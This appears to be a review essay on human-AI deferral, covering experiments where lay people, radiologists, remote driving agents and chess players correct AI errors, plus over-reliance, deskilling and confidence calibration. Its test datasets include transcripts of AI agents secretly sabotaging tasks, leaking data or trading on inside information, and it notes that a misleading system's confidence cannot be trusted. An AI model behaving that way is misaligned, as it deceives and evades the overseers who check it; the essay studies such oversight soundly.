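Shi and colleagues tested rules of that kind and many others. In July and August 2026, they had 416 people answer 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI safety. The questions asked, for instance, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an AI's report to its manager was deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer. The AI systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

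Sonnet and people were almost equally accurate, with Sonnet right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Only people were right on 12.7% (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk), so a perfect selector would have scored 78.0%. The researchers chose tasks that left room for improvement, excluding datasets on which a trial model scored 70% or more. One excluded dataset was on finding hidden backdoors in code, where AI was right 96% of the time. The opportunity is therefore probably smaller in safety work generally.

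Pairing Sonnet with people also worked better than pairing it with Gemini, although people and Gemini were about equally accurate. The correlation between people and the models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. On the test questions, a perfect selector would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and people, and 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. A second AI costs much less to consult than people do, but it repeats more of the first AI's mistakes.

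Shi and colleagues tested rules that captured little of this opportunity. They covered 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing of AI with people. In half of these, the people had help from an AI. For each combination, they compared the rule that did best on the test questions with the better of the two sources on that dataset. Selecting rules by their test results favoured the rules, but they still averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

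Pooling the datasets gives a slightly better result. Over all 3,163 test questions, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, only one of the 12 percentage points available. The baseline is easier to beat here because it uses Sonnet on every dataset, including those where people did better.

Some rules sent people few or no questions. With Gemini, a confidence threshold sent people only 54 questions and corrected 15 of the 418 errors that people could have corrected. A rule based on both Gemini's confidence and people's confidence sent them none. Rules that sent people more questions corrected more of the AI's errors but also replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones.

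The AI's uncertainty often predicted poorly whether people or the AI would do better. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet was unsure, meaning that at most three of its five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these questions, people were right more often about culture (33 times to Sonnet's 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 times to people's 11).

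The researchers therefore tried to predict people's advantage directly, as the theory of learning to defer recommends. Using 794 training questions, they fitted a predictor of whether people would do better than a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The predictor used the model's internal state after it had read a question but before it answered. It sent 96% of about 3,100 test questions to people and got only 13 more right than always asking people. Most of the available gain came from simply preferring people to a weak model.

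They also turned the patterns from the earlier nine-dataset study into written instructions. A language model read each question and sent it to people if it involved, for example, social manipulation or a simple web search. On average, this method scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patterns that separated human from AI strengths in one set of tasks were of little use in another, so a designer would probably have to measure them again for each new task.

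### Over-reliance on the AI's answer

In most of the results so far, the people who received cases worked without help. Showing them what the AI found might improve their answers, but it might also cause over-reliance, where people accept an AI's answer when their own unaided answer would have been better. The risk is greatest on flagged cases, because the AI is wrong on so many of them.

Jain and colleagues tested this by giving different groups different parts of the AI checker's output. The table shows how individual people did on the 280 flagged sentences. The 45% figure is inferred from the other two figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.

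| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but people then accepted many of its errors. Of the nine forms of help, only the search results with quotations improved overall accuracy significantly. Showing people a case for each verdict did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either. Offering people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right did not reduce over-reliance.

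To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the flagged sentences, and the combination reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the repeat.

In a later round, individual people without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, possibly because of practice. Deferral still worked. The combination reached 90.3% accuracy, which implies that the majority was right on about 78% of the flagged sentences. But the search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and people who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence were less accurate than people with no help.

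#### Showing the two likeliest answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests two other forms of assistance on the questions the AI was least sure of. In the first, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

About two thirds of this improvement came on questions the AI had already answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people still adopted it in 61% of cases. This kind of assistance can make a person look much more accurate while adding little to the combined system, because the AI already had most of those answers right.

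The suggestions were most useful when people could check them easily. For example, people who saw a suggested answer to a question about a long story knew what to look for in the text. The suggestions were least useful on tedious tasks, such as working through a long logical expression, where people seemed to use them as a shortcut. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

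#### Delegating parts of a question

In the second form of assistance, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

Delegation worked when the parts were separate facts. On the 20 flagged questions that required looking things up, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. But across all the flagged questions, its accuracy was 29.5%, lower than that of either people or the AI alone. On the science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

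It got none of the 17 deception transcripts right, though random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The model had broken down the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. When the assistant in a transcript gave gardening advice, for example, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In two of the three deception datasets, the model was also confident of nearly all its answers, so people received almost none of the smaller questions.

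#### Revised versions of both methods

Shi and colleagues tried to correct these faults. They showed people three possible answers in random order, so nobody could tell which the AI preferred. They also changed subtask delegation so that the model stated the overall question and explained how each subtask related to it. Sonnet supplied the possible answers, and Gemini supplied the subtasks.

With the new version of delegation, scores no longer collapsed on deception. On one dataset of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task, people scored 72% with delegation and about 61% without it. But Gemini also scored 72% on its own, so the people may have added nothing. On the questions about culture, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers before people saw them, and most people only had to review its work.

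Over-reliance got worse. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's three possible answers. Opportunity, the share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong, therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the AI got right. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and 64.5% with delegation.

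In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving inside information. It admitted in its report to its manager that it had considered the tips, so the correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three people who worked unaided got this right. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all said the report was deceptive, and were less confident than the unaided group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to send this case to people. Deferral would have corrected the error if those people had not seen Sonnet's suggestions.

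Using confidence to decide whether the AI or a person answered each question made this worse, because it removed most of the benefit of assistance and kept much of the harm. On questions the AI got right, the rule usually kept the AI's answer, so people's improvement on those questions hardly mattered. On questions the AI got wrong, combining Sonnet with assisted people was 7.2 points less accurate than combining it with unaided people. With Gemini, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

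The size of these effects is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran each form of assistance as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. An early version of their software also discarded about a quarter of the unaided group's answers on culture because of how people had typed them, which accounted for most of the apparent advantage of delegation on that dataset until the researchers fixed it. But the drop on the AI's errors appeared with both models and both methods, and it agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's verdict.

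### Why fact-checking was different

The three studies' results agree more closely on similar tasks. The two later studies both included FACTS Search, a dataset of questions that people can answer by searching the web. The table compares their FACTS Search results with those of the original fact-checking experiment, using unaided people and the best rule tested.

| Task and AI | AI alone | Majority of people | Combination |
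|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| FACTS Search, GPT-5-mini | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| FACTS Search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 89.6% |

GPT-5-mini's gain was only three questions, but Sonnet's was statistically significant. Deferral seems to help with looking up facts even in the studies where it helped little overall.

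The likely reason is that people can look up answers they don't know. Someone with no special knowledge can search for the name of an actor's first film and read it off a web page. People got 12 FACTS Search questions right that GPT-5-mini did not, and each needed just one such search. The AI did better on questions that required several facts in sequence. On a logic puzzle, by contrast, people have only the text that the AI has already read, so they have to reason better than it did.

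The advantage also depends on the AI. On FACTS Search, a perfect selector could have added 10 points to Sonnet's accuracy but only 4 to Gemini's. Gemini made fewer errors, so people had less to correct, and its actual gain was too small to distinguish from chance. So deferral can stop helping even on a task that people do well.

The original experiment had two further advantages. Its AI was much less accurate on the sentences it was unsure of, so the threshold selected a group of sentences on which people could easily beat it. About five or six people also voted on each case, instead of three. Voting helps a lot on hard questions. On the questions GPT-5-mini flagged, the majority of three people was 7 points more accurate than one person. A designer who tests deferral with a panel and then sends real cases to one employee will probably see a smaller gain, or a loss.

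The studies are not fully independent, because Rishub Jain, joint first author of the DeepMind study, also led the other two. His later results were much less favourable to deferral than his first, so they don't suggest that he was looking for a particular answer. But no other group has repeated the comparison across as many tasks.

### Experts and stronger AI

The people in these experiments were members of the public who do online tasks for pay, not experts, and they typically spent a few minutes on each question. Three lay people may be unable to correct an AI on graduate-level chemistry when one chemist could do it easily. The poor results on science and expert questions are therefore weak evidence about how well deferral to a radiologist or an engineer would work.

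The AI systems were not clearly superhuman either. The largest average gap was 19 points, between GPT-5-mini and lay people, and in the most recent study the AI and the people performed almost equally well. Companies have since released stronger models, which will flag different cases, so we can't assume the gains and losses measured here apply to them.

Testing deferral on stronger models will also be harder, because every experiment needs a set of correct answers. Jain and colleagues expect these to become harder to get from experts as AI improves. If the AI is better than the people who wrote the answers, some of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key, and people who make the same mistakes will seem to have corrected it.

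Shi and colleagues examined a transcript on which people seemed to have relied too much on the AI. The AI had called the agent's behaviour suspicious, the people had agreed, and the answer key had marked them wrong. But the researchers found that the agent had leaked data, as the AI had described. The answer key apparently recorded only whether the agent's secret task had succeeded.

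## Evidence from medicine, driving and chess

Professionals ought to be better receivers than the online workers in these experiments, because they have training and often know things about a case that the AI does not. The most detailed evidence comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals.

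### Radiologists with and without AI

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals and estimated how likely it was that each patient had various abnormalities. Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether the radiologists saw probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and whether they saw contextual information. This information was the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses. One group of radiologists read every patient's X-rays under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital as the correct answer.

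CheXpert separated patients with an abnormality from those without one better than 78% of the radiologists did (its AUROC was 0.85). Showing radiologists its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. They also took about 4% longer. Contextual information, however, reduced the average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI's prediction improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. A deferral system sends those uncertain cases to people.

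To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds of final belief = d × log-odds of own belief + b × strength of the AI's evidence.

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have d = b = 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26. Radiologists therefore gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This second error, signal dependence neglect, is a general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues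 assume in their theory.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction by itself would multiply those odds by four. If the AI has detected something the radiologist has not counted, the correct probability is 50%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would reach only 30%. If the AI is responding to the same shadow the radiologist has already counted, the correct probability is still 20%, so 30% is too high. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it.

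The adjustment can even go in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI puts one patient's chance at 25%. If the radiologist has noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to give 60%, the 25% should make the radiologist less worried, even though it is above the 10% average. The table shows how often such conflicts arose and what happened to accuracy. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22.

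| The AI's evidence taken by itself, compared with what it really adds | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares. The losses come from counting the same evidence twice. Automation neglect can't explain them, because a person who only gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it.

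### Giving each case to the radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to work out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They counted a radiologist's time as a $10 cost and did the main calculation for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing a diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and the AI should mainly divide the cases between them instead of working on the same ones together.

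This result supports deferral. CheXpert was better on average than most of the radiologists, but they did better on the cases where it was uncertain, so handing those cases to them still helped. The result also agrees with the experiments in which lay people did worse on the AI's errors after seeing its answer. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, and the researchers suggest studying whether training could get them to do so.

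CheXpert dates from 2019, and a current system would be unsure of different cases. It might also receive the patient's history, which hospitals have kept out of training data largely for legal and practical reasons. That would shrink the radiologists' information advantage without any change in their skill. The experiment also measured correctness against the judgments of five specialists who saw the history, so readers scored better by judging as the specialists did, and neither people nor AI could gain by being right where the specialists were wrong.

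### Why groups of people and AI can still do better

*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study with a more encouraging result. The researchers compared over 40,000 diagnoses made by medical professionals and five language models from more than 2,100 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of medical cases with known diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but groups of both people and models were more accurate still. Adding one person to a group of models improved accuracy, as did adding one model to a group of people. When the models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis.

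The two studies are compatible because they combined human and AI judgments differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists had to judge how much the AI's prediction added to their own reading. The Max Planck researchers simulated their groups by combining diagnoses that people and models had already given, so nobody could give an AI's answer too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar potential benefit when they used a statistical formula to combine the judgments, which achieved an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists had useful information, but they lost its benefit when they combined it with the AI's prediction themselves.

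The type of question probably also matters. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. But a vignette may have hundreds of possible diagnoses, so people and models will often name different diseases when they are wrong, and an answer that several of them share is more likely to be right. The Max Planck study found that the benefit was greatest on complex, open-ended questions.

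A weaker reader can still find what a stronger one misses. In an example that Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave to Knowable Magazine (2026), an AI detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90%, but the radiologists still find some of the 5% that the AI missed. If the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses were independent, the radiologists would find 90% of the nodules the AI missed, and together they would detect 99.5%. Shared misses would make the gain smaller. A clinic would reach 99.5% only by acting whenever either reports a nodule, so it would also act on the false alarms of both.

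The study used text vignettes rather than real patients and considered diagnosis but not treatment, so it does not settle whether this works in a hospital. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, and newer models may leave people fewer errors to correct. The groups also needed a person on every case, which costs much more than deferral. A clinic could limit the expense by collecting a doctor's independent diagnosis only on flagged cases and combining it with the AI's by formula. Agarwal and colleagues warn that doctors may report their answers strategically if they know a formula will adjust them.

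### Utah's prescribing pilot

Deferral is one way to decide which cases people review. Another is sorting them by severity and complexity, as in a pilot that Utah began in October 2026. It allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for the company for twelve months, without endorsing its technology. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

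Physicians review less as the number of patients grows. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
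| Third | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move on, the company must reach the patient count, show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions has a similar structure. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute says physicians review the first 250 patients as they come in and the next 1,000 afterwards.

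This schedule has an advantage over deferral because it does not depend on the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI confidently chooses the wrong treatment for 10 of 1,000 patients in a month. A confidence threshold would flag none of them, while a random 10% sample would include one on average. The sample would not protect the other nine patients, but over several months the state could use the results to estimate how often confident errors occur.

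Meeting the conditions for moving on is weaker evidence than it appears. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement with physicians can't show that the AI is better than they are, because a case in which it is right and they are wrong counts against it. In the first stage, the physicians also see the prescription they are judging, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that some may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. A better test would have them prescribe before seeing the AI's choice.

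### What driverless cars ask people

A driverless car cannot hand its work to a person the way a clinic hands over a scan, because the situation may change in a second and the person may be thousands of miles away. Operators have therefore given the person a smaller job. Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service, and its *Fleet response* (2024) compares asking for this help to phoning a friend. When a car meets a situation it finds ambiguous, it can ask a remote agent for help, and the agent looks at its camera feeds and supplies context. The agent may indicate that a lane is closed, tell the car which lane to use or, in the most complicated situations, propose a path. The software treats the answer as one input among several and continues to drive.

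Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about 34 rides for each hour of an agent's time. The agents answer specific requests, and the software may reject their advice. Waymo also told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, that a car may ask for context even when it could confidently proceed, so its requests aren't limited to uncertainty-based deferral. According to *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, the company told the senator that its software resolves most requests before a person responds.

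Other arrangements give people more control. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car remotely (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla told Markey that its remote staff occasionally drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waymo's researchers report that its cars crash less than human drivers do. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 85%. The cars still have reason to ask human agents for help, because the crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary miles, while the requests come from the few places where the road is confusing. The agents also help with a different task from the one at which the car outperforms people. Steering and braking depend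 on fast reactions and constant attention, while judging whether a row of cones closes a lane, or what a police officer's gesture means, depends on general knowledge of what people intend. A person who drives worse than the software can still interpret the cones correctly, just as a nurse can supply a fact to an AI that diagnoses better than she does.

The safety figures also come from cars that had this help available, so they can't be used to determine how often the cars would crash or block a street if nobody answered their requests.

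If a car's software could recognise and reject every dangerous suggestion, a bad answer from an agent would do little harm, and asking would be worthwhile even if agents were often wrong. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Bad advice is hardest for a car to recognise when it is unsure what it is looking at, which is also when it asks for help.

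### Chess

Chess offers a longer record than medicine or driving, and the result of each game shows who was right without anyone having to judge. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he helped start advanced chess, in which each player may consult a computer during the game. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalled drawing his first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The computers had removed the tactical mistakes that usually separated the two players.

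For some years, people with engines beat engines alone. Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won against a field that included grandmasters with strong machines. The amateurs left most of the chess to the engines. They contributed mainly through their skill at deciding which positions the engines should examine more deeply and at comparing the engines' recommendations. In deferral terms, they acted as selectors and directed the use of computing time.

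The advantage of mixed teams later became harder to find. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that mixed teams had won 53 games in a tournament that year and engines alone had won 42. Those totals are weak evidence, since they depend on how many of each entered and whom they played. In a comparable tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone finished first. Engines have become far stronger since then, and someone who overrules one because another move looks better is usually making a mistake.

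In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. They still choose openings, decide where to use computing time and look for positions that an opponent's engine evaluates wrongly. But nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This doesn't prove that people contribute nothing, because chess is probably a draw with accurate play. Once both sides' engines make almost no losing errors, even a very good human partner has almost nothing to correct.

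However, chess is unusually favourable to machines because the rules are fixed, the board contains all the information, and an engine can test its ideas by playing out the consequences. A doctor may learn from a patient that the pain began last week, but a chess player has no similar way to get information that the engine lacks. The history of chess is therefore a better guide to tasks where people and AI have the same information than to tasks where people can find out more.

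### Receivers who lose practice

Using AI may also make people worse at answering flagged cases. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. This rate, one measure of a doctor's skill, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

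The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A plausible explanation is that they had come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

The study was observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. Patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they recorded. After the AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Yet according to an analysis of 43 trials described in Knowable Magazine, AI assistance reveals more polyps. Either the doctors' own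 searching had deteriorated too much for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation would account for part of the fall without any loss of skill.

Even a moderate loss of skill could make deferral counterproductive. The detection rate fell by about a fifth. If people's accuracy on the flagged sentences in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment fell by the same proportion, from about 71% to 56%, it would be below the AI's 60.5%, and deferring to people on those sentences would make the results worse. This is only an illustration, since it applies a change in endoscopists' detection rate to fact-checkers' accuracy, which is a different measure of a different task.

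The Polish doctors used AI as an assistant, whereas deferral changes which cases doctors see. In the Dutch breast-screening scheme, radiologists would no longer read the 38% of scans that the AI decides by itself, so a larger share of the scans they did read would be doubtful. That might sharpen their skill on difficult scans or weaken their sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. The Polish study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

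Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a clinic should track how often each radiologist accepts the AI's result. If a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from an AI that is 95% accurate, someone should talk to them. The acceptance rate can show that a radiologist defers too much, but not whether they have lost the ability to recognise the AI's errors or just don't look for them. To find out, the clinic would have to give its radiologists some scans with known answers and no AI prediction.

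## Whether the AI's confidence can be trusted on tasks people cannot mark

Researchers measure calibration by comparing an AI's confidence with how often it is right, so they need to know the right answers. On tasks beyond human competence, those answers may be missing, late or wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime. If a judge jails the suspect, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

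In research mathematics, marking can take experts a long time, and they may disagree. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that "a majority of assessors" accepted six solutions to a set of problems by Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, so some assessors may have dissented. Records of what people already know can also be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI search through 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. Experts classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Even easy questions can have faulty answer keys. *Humanity's First Exam* reports an audit of 251 groups of questions that most people could answer, in which 115 were discarded for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults.

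Sending flagged cases to a checking procedure or a larger computation instead of a person does not solve this problem. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and flags 20 of those errors. Even if every flagged case is then answered correctly, 30 errors remain because the AI did not flag them. If nobody can mark the answers, nobody knows whether the AI flagged 20 of its errors or 45. If a system has reasons to mislead, its reported confidence is not independent evidence that its answers are right.

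### Calibrating on easier tasks

A designer could correct the AI's confidence on tasks that people can mark, then apply the same correction to harder ones. This works only if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays about the same as tasks get harder, but in most tests the gap grows.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

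To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US life tables give the true chance, so the researchers could mark the models' confidence without knowing when any particular person died. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

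One explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier. A correction based on easy tasks can therefore do harm. If an AI is right on 95% of easy questions but only 85% confident, the designer will raise its confidence, which makes it even more overconfident on hard questions.

On the life-expectancy questions, the confidence of models that reason before answering was off by 4 points on average, compared with 15 points for other models. But models were still overconfident in other tests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points on the standard set and 42 on the hard one, and the gap widened for every model.

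A model trained to report accurate confidence can still be overconfident on hard questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model was overconfident by 23 points on a set of hard mathematics problems and by 52 points on a set of factual questions, but underconfident on easier mathematics. An additional training step reduced the gaps on the two harder sets to 12 and 31 points.

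Learned confidence signals can also fail to transfer between subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable improvement from transferring one between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Transfer between versions of the same model is more promising. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence estimator kept an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 when researchers moved it between stages of a model's training, but it became less reliable when a different training method had changed the model more.

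A designer therefore has some reason to reuse an estimator on the next version of a model for the same kind of question. The designer can also calibrate on easy questions and measure how much the gap between confidence and accuracy grows on the hardest questions that people can still mark. For questions too hard for people to mark, the designer can only guess how large the gap is.

### Waiting for outcomes

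The answers to some questions become known later. If an AI forecasts many elections, a researcher can wait for the results and check whether the candidates it gave a 70% chance of winning won 70% of the time.

Waiting for outcomes may take too long to be useful. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote 900 forecasting questions about events up to 2028 and tested them on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. By the time all the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to use them only to measure the calibration of an obsolete model. Researchers can ask about past events instead, but the outcomes may be in the AI's training data. Some events also have no useful precedent. Before 2020, for example, there were few suitable past questions for testing forecasts about a pandemic.

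When errors are rare, it takes many outcomes to detect overconfidence. Suppose an AI reports 99% confidence but is right only 97% of the time, so it makes three times as many errors as its confidence implies. About a fifth of the time, it will still make at most one error in 100 predictions and so look well calibrated.

A prediction can also change the outcome. If an AI predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers close it for repairs, the bridge stays up and the prediction looks wrong. And an outcome may depend on many decisions. The result of a chess game shows whether an engine won, but not which of its moves were mistakes. Waiting for outcomes therefore works best for frequent, short-term predictions that do not affect the outcome, such as tomorrow's weather.

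### Checking answers against each other

Fluri and colleagues propose a test that needs no known answers. It uses related questions whose right answers must obey a rule. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win without doing so. If the AI's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

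Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any person, evaluates chess positions consistently. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of the different orientations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the positions, or about 180. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which gave White a chance to checkmate, Leela's estimate for Black was 0%.

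These failures were rare, and having Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced their number by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But an algorithm that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

#### Why passing the checks does not prove an answer right

Suppose an AI gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance of no rain. The two must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, though the check cannot show which. Forecasts of 40% and 60% would pass, but so would 90% and 10%, and at most one of those pairs can be right. Many wrong forecasts therefore pass the check along with the right ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes several checks of this kind.

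A violation proves an error only if the rule applies. Two versions of a question may look equivalent but differ slightly in meaning, so Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They applied ten kinds of consistency check to several language models and compared the violations with the models' errors once the outcomes were known. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The researchers note that part of the relationship may exist because better models do better at both. The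 correlations are also based on each model's overall performance, so they can help a designer choose between models but cannot show which of a model's forecasts to trust.

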